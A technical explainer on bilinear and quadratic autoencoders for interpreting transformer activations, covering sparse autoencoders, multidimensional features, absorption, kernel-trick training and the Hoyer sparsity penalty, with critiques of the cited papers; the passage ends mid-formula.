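# Bilinear and quadratic autoencoders for interpreting transformer models

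## What problem are quadratic autoencoders meant to solve?

A bilinear autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into parts a person can study. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute and how. The field's standard tool, the sparse autoencoder, describes each part as a direction in space, while a bilinear autoencoder uses a quadratic function, the kind found in the equations of circles, ellipses and hyperbolas. The argument for using quadratic functions is that some concepts do not seem to fit on one direction, and that the parts sparse autoencoders find are hard to interpret one at a time or to combine.

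### Activations and superposition

A transformer language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using a stack of layers. After each layer, each token has a vector of d numbers, called its activation and written x from here on. The dimension d ranges from several hundred in small models to many thousands in large ones. Later layers compute from these vectors, so the information that earlier layers have computed about a token, such as that it is a surname or that its sentence is in French, must be recoverable from them.

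Most of the d numbers do not have a meaning of their own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. A network can therefore give each concept, or feature, its own direction and store far more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Superposition causes some interference, because one active feature makes others look slightly active. If features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, they seldom interfere with one another, and a nonlinear step can filter out the small errors. This step is usually the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

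To show the effect, Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. The data were synthetic, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

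Their account of features as directions has since become known as the linear representation hypothesis. In symbols, an activation is a sum

x = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₖwₖ

in which each w is a fixed direction, each z says how strongly its feature is present, and most of the z values are zero. One reason to expect this is practical: a layer begins with a linear map, so it can pick out a direction in a single step. There was also older evidence from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

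### The sparse autoencoder

If the hypothesis is right, what remains is to find the directions. Mathematicians call this dictionary learning: given many vectors, find a large stock of directions such that each vector is a sum of only a few. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does it with two formulas. The encoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

and the decoder rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

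The vector z has many more entries than x. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, a unit of the dictionary, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty for having many latents active at once. The number of active latents isn't differentiable, so in practice the penalty is applied to the sum of their values, or the encoder keeps only the largest few. The encoder's nonlinearity matters because, according to the review of the theory in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost as the square of their number.

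Researchers usually interpret a latent by collecting the tokens on which its value is highest and looking for what those tokens have in common. But a dictionary can have tens of thousands of latents. Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs from Google DeepMind, includes versions with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for a single layer of a small model.

### Concepts that take up more than one direction

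Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, pointed out that the linear representation hypothesis claims both that activations are sparse sums of features and that every feature lies along a single line. They disputed the second claim.

Engels and colleagues first needed a test for whether a feature is truly two-dimensional. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into independent features or into features that never occur together. Latitude and longitude fail this test because they are roughly independent, and a set of dog breeds fails because it splits into features that never occur together. Real data never meet the definition exactly, so the researchers scored each feature by how close it comes.

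SAEs can help find irreducible features indirectly. Suppose a model stores some concept as a circle. Two latents could reconstruct every point on it, but both would have to be active nearly all the time, which the sparsity penalty discourages, so training favors many latents that each point to a different part of the circle. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents with similar directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting clouds of points. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Their groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on the irreducibility score. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, had circles for days and months.

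A model might not use a shape that appears in its activations, so the next experiments tested whether models calculate with it. They used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", 49 for weekdays and 144 for months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly, and Mistral 7B 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so having the shape is not enough. In Llama and Mistral, Engels and colleagues then located the circle in the activation of the day or month token, moved the point to where a different day or month would sit, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation from another prompt.

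That is strong evidence that a plane, rather than a single direction, carries the information, but weaker evidence that such features are common. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable ones and said they did not know why. They also count the circles as linear in a looser sense, since each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace.

Researchers now disagree about whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign that Mistral 7B places intermediate times between the days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, but doubt that interpretation. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to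 time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. When they moved an early-layer activation round the circle in equal steps, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days.

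Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle formed by the days consists of seven separate states, though they tested only this one concept, which has seven values to begin with. If they are right, seven ordinary directions crowded into a plane would describe the weekdays fairly well, and the best-known example against the one-direction view is weaker evidence than it seemed. A list of those directions would still leave out the order of the days.

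*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proposes a theory of what shapes like these might mean. It treats a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as hues on a colour wheel or years on a time line. The first hypothesis is that each value corresponds continuously to one direction in activation space. The directions then trace out a manifold, a curve or surface with the same basic form as the concept, so a time line becomes a curve and a yearly cycle becomes a loop. The second hypothesis is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of their directions falls as the distance between the values grows. From these hypotheses, the paper proves that the length of a path along the manifold equals the length of the matching path in the concept, up to a constant factor.

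The theory also gives a reason why the curves bend through more dimensions than seem necessary. An arc is enough for later layers to read off a quantity t by linear projection, but the curve has to bend through additional directions if they are also to read off t², t³ and so on.

Modell and colleagues tested this on colour names and calendar dates, using an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors, and on years in GPT-2 small. The years lay along their curve in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.97. A plain count of years fitted the distances along the curve badly, because the curve spreads recent years further apart. When Modell and colleagues measured distance on the scale log(2019 − year), 2019 being the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation between path lengths rose to 0.99. For dates it was 0.97, and for colours they call the fit only weakly plausible. The logarithmic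 scale is a reasonable guess, but they adopted it after the first one had failed on the same data, and someone has to guess a distance for every concept. The results still support the idea that some concepts have a shape as well as a direction.

### Latents that depend on other latents

Modell and colleagues also conjectured that an SAE's latents tile a manifold, and that this explains much of feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. For example, "math" might split into "algebra", "geometry" and others. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". They do not regard this as a serious problem, since both latents are easy to recognise.

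Chanin and colleagues were more worried by a related effect that they named absorption. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 seems to mean "starts with S", and it detects this feature with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. Yet it does not fire on the token "short". Latent 1085, which responds to the word "short" in its various spellings, fires instead. Its direction contains about a fifth as much of "starts with S" as that of latent 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly on this token, so the model still receives the same amount of "starts with S". When they removed that component from latent 1085, the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

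The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Every "short" starts with S, so an SAE that represents the two features separately must activate two latents on this word. If the "short" latent also includes the "starts with S" direction, the SAE can reconstruct the activation equally well with one latent. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial, orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present. The features were linear directions without superposition, so SAEs can fail this way even when the linear hypothesis holds. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they examined, with more in wider and sparser ones. They set the thresholds of their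 absorption measure by inspection and think it underestimates the amount of absorption.

In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) treat splitting and absorption as symptoms of a general problem. Each latent's label is correct only within some region of inputs, called its domain, and the latent's own weights don't show where that region ends. For example, "starts with S" means "starts with S, unless a more specific latent fires instead". Finding the exceptions requires running data through the model to see which latents fire together. This seems a fair description of the problem, but quadratic latents may have it too, because Dooms and Gauderis also train theirs with a penalty that favours sparse activity, and rewarding sparsity produces absorption.

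Their other complaint is that when a concept is spread over several latents, it is hard to study the latents' sum. Adding latents is easy in the decoder, where directions add, but hard in the encoder. For example, the sum of two latents with values ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) is x₁ + x₂ where both coordinates are positive, x₁ or x₂ alone where only that one is positive, and zero elsewhere. The region where the sum exceeds 1 has a boundary made of three straight pieces joined at corners. Each further latent in a new direction can double the number of cases, so thirty latents may need more than a billion. The sum is still well defined, but no short formula shows its shape.

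### Quadratic forms in two dimensions

Quadratic functions behave better under addition, and an activation with only two entries is enough to show how. Consider the function

q(x) = x₁(3x₁ + 4x₂) = 3x₁² + 4x₁x₂.

Every term of q is a coefficient times a product of two entries of x, so q is a quadratic form. We can write any quadratic form as xᵀAx, where A is a square matrix of coefficients. For q, A could have the rows (3, 4) and (0, 0). Only the total coefficient of x₁x₂ matters, so we can split the 4 equally between the two off-diagonal entries. This gives the symmetric part of A, W = ½(A + Aᵀ), with the rows (3, 2) and (2, 0). Each quadratic form has exactly one symmetric matrix, so we can compare two forms by comparing these matrices.

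The eigenvectors of W are the directions that W merely stretches, and the eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches them. Multiplying W by (2, 1) gives (8, 4), so the eigenvalue is 4. Multiplying W by (1, −2) gives (−1, 2), so the eigenvalue is −1. The two directions are perpendicular. If we scale them to length 1, q becomes a weighted sum of squares:

q(x) = 4 · ((2x₁ + x₂)/√5)² − 1 · ((x₁ − 2x₂)/√5)².

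Because one eigenvalue is positive and the other is negative, q increases as x moves away from the origin in either direction along the first eigenvector, and decreases as x moves away along the second. The curves on which q is constant are therefore hyperbolas. If both eigenvalues were positive, the curves would be ellipses.

The rank of W is its number of nonzero eigenvalues, which is two here. Rank is not very informative in two dimensions, but in a thousand dimensions, a matrix of rank 3 depends on only three directions, which we can plot.

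There is another way to compute q that matters later. Put all the products of pairs of entries of x into a table, written xxᵀ. For x = (1, 2) its rows are (1, 2) and (2, 4). Multiply W and xxᵀ place by place and add up the results:

3·1 + 2·2 + 2·2 + 0·4 = 11,

which is also what the formula for q gives. This operation is the Frobenius inner product, written ⟨W, xxᵀ⟩. It is the ordinary dot product applied to tables. So q is quadratic in x but linear in xxᵀ, and most of the machinery of linear methods can be carried over to the larger space, the product space, in which xxᵀ lies.

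We can add a second form, x₂(3x₂ − 4x₁), whose symmetric matrix has rows (0, −2) and (−2, 3). The two matrices sum to one with rows (3, 0) and (0, 3), so the sum of the forms is 3x₁² + 3x₂². The level curves of both forms are hyperbolas, but those of their sum are circles. However many quadratic forms we add, the result is a single quadratic form that holds for every input.

### From gated linear units to a dictionary

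Quadratic forms are close to something that transformers already compute. Between their attention steps, transformers apply a block of ordinary network layers to each activation, and in many recent models this block contains a gated linear unit (GLU). A GLU multiplies the activation by two matrices L and R, passes one result through a gate function σ, and multiplies the two results entry by entry. A third matrix C then mixes the products:

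GLU(x) = C(σ(Lx) ⊙ Rx),

where ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. According to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024), the variant most common in large language models at that time was SwiGLU, in which σ is a smooth curve called Swish. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) lists this variant along with one that has no gate function at all, the bilinear layer.

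Without σ, the j-th product is (lⱼ·x)(rⱼ·x), where lⱼ and rⱼ are the j-th rows of L and R. This is a quadratic form with matrix lⱼrⱼᵀ. In the example above, l = (1, 0) and r = (3, 4), so the product is x₁(3x₁ + 4x₂). The matrix lrᵀ has rank 1, but its symmetric part has rank 2 unless l and r are parallel. C takes weighted sums of these products, so every output of a bilinear layer is a quadratic form xᵀWx whose matrix W we can compute directly from the weights. Dooms and Gauderis say, citing earlier work, that dropping σ has a negligible effect on accuracy. That finding is about layers inside a working network, so it supports using bilinear layers as components but isn't evidence that a dictionary made from one will find meaningful features.

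A bilinear autoencoder uses these units as its latents. Each latent has the value zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx, and the decoder rebuilds the table of products xxᵀ instead of x, so the encoder and decoder are both linear in the product space. Dooms and Gauderis, who credit the design to earlier work, explained it in an October 2025 paper, added ways to make the latents sparse and to order and cluster them, and used it to look for manifolds. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (May 2026), Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues developed the idea into a family of dictionaries, from latents that measure a single direction to latents that mix many, and trained them on Qwen 3.5, a recent open language model. Both papers argue that one latent can capture a whole low-dimensional subspace, such as the plane of the weekdays, where an SAE would need several. They also argue that because each latent is a matrix,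 researchers can add latents, compare them and work out their geometry from the weights, without running any text through the model.

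## How does a bilinear autoencoder work, and how is it trained?

A bilinear autoencoder has three matrices of trained weights, L, R and C, with the same roles as in the gated linear unit. L and R each have h rows of d numbers, so an activation x gives h products. C has k rows, one for each latent, and row i holds the weights with which latent i adds up the products:

zᵢ = Cᵢ₁(l₁·x)(r₁·x) + Cᵢ₂(l₂·x)(r₂·x) + … + Cᵢₕ(lₕ·x)(rₕ·x).

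This equals xᵀWᵢx, where Wᵢ is the sum of the h matrices lⱼrⱼᵀ with the same weights. These matrices are the dictionary's atoms, and different latents can share them.

Dooms and colleagues trained autoencoders with d = 1,024, h = 16,384 and k = 8,192. Storing all 8,192 matrices Wᵢ would take about 8.6 billion numbers, while L and R together have 34 million and C has at most 134 million. The autoencoder therefore stores only L, R and C, and researchers compute an individual Wᵢ when they want to inspect it.

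The decoder multiplies each latent's matrix by the latent's value and adds up the results:

X̂ = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + zₖWₖ.

A bilinear autoencoder is trained to reconstruct X = xxᵀ. Its weights are tied, meaning that the decoder reuses the encoder's matrices. Both papers report that untying them makes almost no difference to the results.

To see why the whole map is linear in the product space, write each Wᵢ as one long row of d² numbers, stack the rows into a matrix 𝒲, and write X as one long column. Encoding is then z = 𝒲X, decoding is X̂ = 𝒲ᵀz, and together they give

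X̂ = 𝒲ᵀ𝒲X.

The only nonlinear step is forming the products, and there is no ReLU.

A linear autoencoder can learn to copy its input if it has at least as many latents as the input has entries. For example, an SAE with 8,192 latents and no sparsity penalty could copy an activation with 1,024 entries. A bilinear autoencoder reconstructs xxᵀ instead, which for the same activation is a symmetric matrix with 524,800 distinct entries. With 8,192 latents, it would have about 64 entries to reconstruct per latent, so it has to discard information even without a sparsity constraint.

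The reconstruction X̂ is also hard to put back into the language model. It usually isn't the product table of any single vector, so it doesn't give us an x̂, and even a perfect copy of xxᵀ determines x only up to its sign. Researchers often test an SAE by replacing the original activation in the model with the SAE's output. To do this with a bilinear autoencoder, they would first need a rule for turning a matrix into a vector.

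### Relation to ICA and PCA

Dooms and colleagues describe sparse reconstruction of the table of products, xxᵀ, as equivalent to applying an older method, reconstruction ICA, to that table. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the data's projections are as independent as possible. For many kinds of data, such as natural images, this amounts to making the projections sparse. Standard ICA requires the directions to be perpendicular and of length 1, so it cannot find more features than the data has dimensions. *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning* (2011) replaced this requirement with a penalty on ‖WᵀWx − x‖², the error of a linear autoencoder with tied weights. Le, Karpenko and colleagues proved there that the penalty and the requirement are closely related when the data are whitened, meaning that every entry has mean 0 and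 variance 1 and no two entries are correlated. In that case the penalty measures how far WᵀW is from the identity matrix.

Replacing x with xxᵀ in their formula gives the error of a bilinear autoencoder, but the proof no longer applies because the entries of xxᵀ are not whitened. The diagonal entries are squares, so their averages are not even zero. The two methods also measure sparsity differently.

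A comparison with principal component analysis (PCA) shows what the reconstruction error achieves on its own. PCA finds the k perpendicular directions that keep the most variance. Schölkopf, Smola and Müller (1998), in *Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem*, extended it to nonlinear features, including polynomial ones, by means of kernels. A kernel is a function that gives the dot product of two transformed vectors without computing the transformed vectors. For tables of products it has a simple form:

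⟨xxᵀ, yyᵀ⟩ = (x·y)².

If the matrices Wᵢ were unconstrained and training minimized only the reconstruction error, the best k latents would span the same space as the first k components of PCA with this kernel, except that kernel PCA normally subtracts the mean first.

However, many different sets of latents span that space. If Q is any rotation of the k latents, replacing 𝒲 with Q𝒲 changes the latents but leaves all reconstructions the same, because 𝒲ᵀQᵀQ𝒲 = 𝒲ᵀ𝒲. In this unrestricted setting, a low reconstruction error is therefore not evidence that the individual latents are meaningful. The sparsity penalty on the latents' values, together with any limit on how many atoms a latent may combine, singles out one set.

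### The kernel trick

Computing the error directly would mean building the table X̂ for every token. With d = 1,024, each table has about a million entries, and a batch of 8,192 tokens needs 8.6 billion. Expanding the square avoids this:

‖X̂ − X‖² = ‖X̂‖² − 2⟨X̂, X⟩ + ‖X‖².

The last term is ‖x‖⁴, because the squares of all the products xᵢxⱼ add up to the square of ‖x‖². For the middle term, X̂ is the sum of the matrices zᵢWᵢ, and ⟨Wᵢ, X⟩ is zᵢ itself, so ⟨X̂, X⟩ is the sum of the zᵢ², or ‖z‖². This step relies on the tied weights. The first term contains the inner product of every pair of latents' matrices:

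‖X̂‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢzⱼ⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩ = zᵀKz,

where the kernel matrix K is the k by k table of the values ⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩. The error is therefore

zᵀKz − 2‖z‖² + ‖X‖²,

and no table of products appears in it. Dividing by ‖X‖² gives a relative error, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an output of all zeros.

K is cheap to compute because the inner product of two atoms factorizes. For atoms lrᵀ and msᵀ, it is (l·m)(r·s). The matrix LLᵀ contains all dot products between rows of L, and RRᵀ does the same for R, so multiplying them entry by entry gives the inner products of all atoms. C then combines the atoms into latents:

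K = C(LLᵀ ⊙ RRᵀ)Cᵀ.

Dooms and colleagues print this formula with the two copies of C transposed the other way, which does not fit the shape they give for C.

A small case can be worked out by hand. Take activations with two entries, and let L and R both have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so that each product is a square. For x = (1, 2) the three products are 1, 4 and 9. Let there be two latents, with rows (0, 1, 0) and (−½, 0, ½) in C. Then

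z₁ = 4 and z₂ = (9 − 1)/2 = 4.

The first latent's matrix has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the second's has rows (0, ½) and (½, ½). Multiplying both by 4 and adding them gives an X̂ with rows (0, 2) and (2, 6), while the true table has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). Two entries are wrong, one by 1 and the other by 2, so the squared error is 5. Since ‖X‖² = 25, the relative error is 0.2.

We can also compute this error with K. LLᵀ has rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). Because R equals L, we square each entry, which only changes the 2 to a 4. Multiplying by C on the left and Cᵀ on the right gives K, with rows (1, ½) and (½, ¾). Then zᵀKz = 16 + 16 + 12 = 44 and ‖z‖² = 32, so the error is 44 − 2 · 32 + 25 = 5, as before.

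Both latents include x₂², so X̂ has 6 where it should have 4. If the second latent measured only x₁x₂, with 1/√2 in the two off-diagonal entries of its matrix, the error would fall to 1. The remaining error comes from x₁², which neither latent includes.

When L and R differ, as they do in the pseudocode of both papers, the formula for K uses the atoms without taking their symmetric parts. The form x₁(3x₁ + 4x₂) from the previous section has l = (1, 0) and r = (3, 4), so the formula gives its matrix a squared length of 1 × 25 = 25. The symmetric matrix for the same form, with rows (3, 2) and (2, 0), has a squared length of 17. The difference of 8 comes from an antisymmetric part that has no effect on any latent's value but adds to the error whenever the latent is active. Training can lower the error by making l and r closer to parallel, or by making the antisymmetric parts of different atoms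 cancel.

The expansion has a precedent in image classification. Xiao, Zhu and Zhao (2013), in *Kernel Reconstruction ICA for Sparse Representation*, applied a kernel transformation to the data and basis vectors of reconstruction ICA and wrote the error entirely in terms of kernel values. If we replace their Gaussian kernel with (x·y)² and their constant term with ‖x‖⁴, we get the error of a bilinear autoencoder whose latents are single squares (w·x)². Their method has no counterpart to C, so its features cannot share atoms. They also found standard optimizers very hard to apply to their loss and updated one basis vector at a time, whereas a bilinear autoencoder trains all its weights together by gradient descent.

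### What the kernel trick costs

For one token, summing 8,192 matrices of a million entries each would take about 8.6 billion multiplications. Computing zᵀKz takes about 67 million, or 128 times fewer. All tokens in a batch share the same K, so the autoencoder computes it once per training step.

It still takes more compute than an SAE, whose compute per token grows in proportion to the number of latents. The encoder and decoder of an SAE with 8,192 latents need about 17 million multiplications for an activation of this size, a quarter of what zᵀKz alone needs. The compute for zᵀKz grows with the square of k, so the gap widens in larger dictionaries. With 65,536 latents, zᵀKz would need 32 times as many multiplications as the SAE. But zᵀKz is needed only during training. After that, the latents' values for a new token are computed from L, R and C, without K.

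Memory is also a concern, because K has 67 million entries and the underlying table of atoms has 268 million. Both papers save memory by splitting the latents into blocks. For each pair of blocks, the program computes the matching piece of K, multiplies it by the latents' values, adds the result to a running total and discards the piece. Because K is symmetric, the program can skip almost half of the pairs. Dooms and colleagues say this takes about the same amount of memory as an ordinary autoencoder.

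### The Hoyer penalty

An SAE trained with a penalty on its latents' values can lower the penalty by making all of them smaller, and some latents shrink until they never activate at all. Researchers call these dead latents. To avoid the problem, Dooms and Gauderis chose a penalty that does not depend on scale, the Hoyer density. It looks at one latent at a time and collects its values on all n tokens of a batch into a vector zᵢ:

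density(zᵢ) = (‖zᵢ‖₁ / ‖zᵢ‖₂ − 1) / (√n − 1).

Here ‖zᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖zᵢ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. If the latent is active on a single token, the two are equal and the density is 0. If it has the same absolute value on every token, their ratio is √n and the density is 1. Normally distributed values score about 0.8. Halving all the values changes nothing. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus the density, averaged over the latents and multiplied by a constant α. (Dooms and Gauderis write a sum over latents in their formula, but their pseudocode takes the average, and with 16,384 latents the choice changes what a given α means.)

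The density differs from the share of tokens on which a latent is active. In a batch of 8,192 tokens, a latent that has equal values on 82 of them (1%) and is zero elsewhere has a density of 0.09. Dooms and Gauderis say that the density of such a vector is at most the share of active tokens, but this does not follow from their formula.

*Bilinear Autoencoders*, a short web summary by Dooms and Gauderis, claims that the measure avoids dead latents altogether. That is plausible, since the penalty does not reward shrinking, but neither paper reports how many latents were dead. The penalty also does not make every latent sparse. With α = 1, the strongest setting in the 2025 experiments, about 2% of latents still had high densities.

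Ignoring scale could also cause trouble for rare concepts. When a batch contains no example of a latent's concept, the latent has only tiny values. If these are spread out like random noise, the latent scores about 0.8, just as it would if they were large, so training pushes it to change even though it is behaving correctly. A concept that occurs less than once in ten thousand tokens must often be missing from a batch of 8,192. Neither paper examines how much this problem matters.

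In 2026, Dooms and colleagues added a learned offset bᵢ for each latent, so that the penalty applies to zᵢ − bᵢ. If a latent has the values 3, 3, 3 and 7 on four tokens, its density is 0.84 without an offset. With bᵢ = 3, the values become 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the density falls to 0. The penalty can therefore favour a latent that stays near a constant value on most tokens and departs from it on a few. In their equations, the offset enters only the penalty, and the decoder still uses the full value zᵢ. The latent in this example would be sparse under the penalty, but it would still add at least three times its matrix to every reconstruction of xxᵀ.

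Even with an offset of zero, a latent is almost never exactly zero, because a quadratic form is zero only on a surface and real activations almost never lie exactly on it. An SAE's ReLU, by contrast, outputs zero for a whole region of inputs. Every latent in a bilinear autoencoder therefore contributes a little to every reconstruction, and researchers have to choose a threshold for calling a latent "active" on a token.

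Dooms and Gauderis measured these contributions for one latent, which responds to possessive pronouns such as "their" and "its". Of 128,000 sampled values, 99% were below 0.00002 in absolute value, and they say that other latents have similar distributions. They write in the text that this autoencoder had no sparsity penalty, but they give α = 1 in the histogram's caption. The result would be more striking if there was no penalty, because the latent would have become selective without any pressure to do so.

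### Making C sparse

Dooms and colleagues name three kinds of latent, which differ only in the constraints on C. For atomic latents, C is the identity matrix, so each latent is a single product. For unrestricted latents, which they call quadratic, every entry of C is free, so a latent can mix all 16,384 atoms. Even these latents are limited, because each one's matrix must be a combination of the same 16,384 atoms, while the space of symmetric matrices of this size has 524,800 dimensions.

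Composite latents lie in between. C has 8,192 × 16,384 entries, or about 134 million, and training keeps only the largest 0.1% of them. The remaining 134,000 or so entries give each latent 16 atoms on average, and each atom appears in about eight latents. Each atom adds at most 2 to the rank, so a latent with 16 atoms has a rank of at most 32, out of a possible 1,024. The 0.1% limit applies to the whole matrix, so one latent can use a single atom while another uses a hundred.

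The pruning happens gradually over the first half of training, until only 0.1% of entries may differ from zero. The number of these entries then stays the same, but the selection can still change. In the last 20% of training, the selection is fixed and only the values of the selected entries change, which Dooms and colleagues say makes training more stable.

The zeros in C are part of the trained weights and hold for every input, so a latent's atoms can be listed without running any data. The Hoyer penalty, by contrast, affects which latents have large values, and these latents differ from token to token. Dooms and colleagues call their constraints a proof of concept and did not systematically test other levels of sparsity, so 0.1% is a workable choice but may not be the best one.

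### The ordered and mixed variants

C replaced an earlier mechanism. The basic autoencoder in the 2025 paper has only L and R, and each of its 16,384 latents is a single product. Dooms and Gauderis then tried two additions, one to rank the latents by importance and one to find latents that belong together.

In PCA the components come in order of importance, so keeping the first hundred gives the best possible reconstruction from a hundred components. An autoencoder's latents have no such order. To create one, Dooms and Gauderis asked for a good reconstruction from the first latent alone, from the first two, from the first three and so on, and added up all the errors. Calculating thousands of reconstructions for each token would be far too slow, but the kernel matrix makes it unnecessary. Latents i and j both appear in every reconstruction that includes the later of the two, so it is enough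 to multiply each entry of K by the number of such reconstructions. With three latents the multipliers are

(3, 2, 1), (2, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 1),

row by row. The −2‖z‖² term needs similar weights, and all of them are then scaled by a constant. The first latent counts in every reconstruction and the last in only one, so the density penalty needs weights that fall along the list as well, or it would hardly affect the early latents.

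The ordered autoencoder reached a low error with fewer latents than the basic one, even when Dooms and Gauderis sorted the basic one's latents afterwards by how much each improved the reconstruction. But with all latents in use, it had a worse tradeoff between density and error. It also placed the dense latents first. As the learning rate fell near the end of training, its reconstruction error rose while the total loss fell, which they take as a sign that the latents were still changing order. They suspect that weighting all the partial reconstructions equally favours the first latents too strongly, but they have not tried a gentler weighting.

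The mixed autoencoder adds a matrix D that compresses the 16,384 latents into 2,048 mixtures, from which the decoder rebuilds xxᵀ:

X̂ = BᵀDᵀDBX,

where B has the basic latents' matrices as its rows. With so few mixtures, latents have to share them, and the entries of DᵀD show which ones do. Dooms and Gauderis used these groups as candidates for manifolds. They also trained a combined version with both ordering and mixing.

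D has the same place in the formula as C in the 2026 paper, but C is sparse and has four times as many outputs. Dooms and Gauderis applied the penalty to the single products before mixing and mentioned the mixtures as an alternative. The 2026 autoencoders apply it to the mixtures, so training itself makes composite latents selective. In 2025, a researcher had to assemble such groups from DᵀD after training.

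### Training setup

Both papers used small models from the Qwen family and a single consumer graphics card, an RTX 4080.

| | Dooms and Gauderis | Dooms and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Qwen3-0.6B-Base | Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base |
| Layers | mainly layer 18 | even-numbered layers |
| Products (h) | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Latents or mixtures | 16,384 latents; 2,048 mixtures in the mixed variant | 8,192 latents |
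| Default α | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Learning rate | 0.01, falling to 0 over the second half | 0.03, constant |
| Tokens per step | 64 × 256 | 32 × 256 |
| Steps | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Training time | about 10 minutes (basic variant) | about 15 minutes |

The 2026 text came from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. In both setups, α rises from zero over the first 256 steps so that the autoencoder learns to reconstruct before it has to be sparse. The 2025 autoencoders scale every activation to length 1, whereas the 2026 equations divide the error by ‖X‖². The 2026 pseudocode divides by ‖x‖² where the equation requires ‖x‖⁴, which gives the wrong error unless the activation has length 1. The listed sizes cannot all apply to the atomic autoencoder, which needs as many products as latents. Dooms and colleagues do not say whether it had 8,192 or 16,384 of each, which matters for any comparison between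 atomic and composite latents.

The amount of training data is also uncertain. Both papers' tables list about 8 million tokens, but multiplying the tokens per step by the number of steps gives 16.8 million for each. Elsewhere in the 2025 paper, Dooms and Gauderis say they trained on 16 million tokens, which agrees with the multiplication. But Dooms and colleagues describe a later run on 64 million tokens as eight times longer, which agrees with the table.

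Both numbers are small, and the main runs probably ended while the autoencoders were still improving. When Dooms and Gauderis trained a larger mixed autoencoder on 256 million tokens, its error kept falling throughout.

Both papers use Muon, a recent optimizer that adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that a few directions do not dominate it. Dooms and Gauderis found that it converged 2 to 10 times faster than Adam, the usual choice, and was less sensitive to other settings. Dooms and colleagues report a speedup of up to 5 times. Starting from orthogonal matrices gave sparser latents and only slightly worse reconstruction than the common Xavier initialization, which draws independent random weights.

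Dooms and Gauderis also put a gate function back into the encoder, as in a standard GLU. Reconstruction got worse and the total loss rose. A gated encoder is also no longer a quadratic form, so matrices cannot represent its latents. The experiment does not isolate the gate's effect, because they also untied the encoder and decoder, although untying alone had made little difference. They report this result without figures, under a heading that calls such findings "anecdata", and say their whole setup is very likely suboptimal because they tested few alternatives.

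## What can a quadratic latent detect that a linear one cannot?

A latent's receptive field is the region of activation space where its value exceeds some threshold τ. The shape of this region limits which concepts a single latent can pick out. A linear latent's receptive field always has one flat boundary. A quadratic latent's boundary can be curved or have two sides, so it can surround a group of activations or separate a plane from everything outside it. However, a quadratic latent has the same value for x and −x.

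### Three hypotheses about activations

The three kinds of latent correspond to three hypotheses about the structure of activations. The most general is the quadratic representation hypothesis, which Dooms and colleagues define by analogy with the linear one. It holds that

xxᵀ = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + zₖWₖ,

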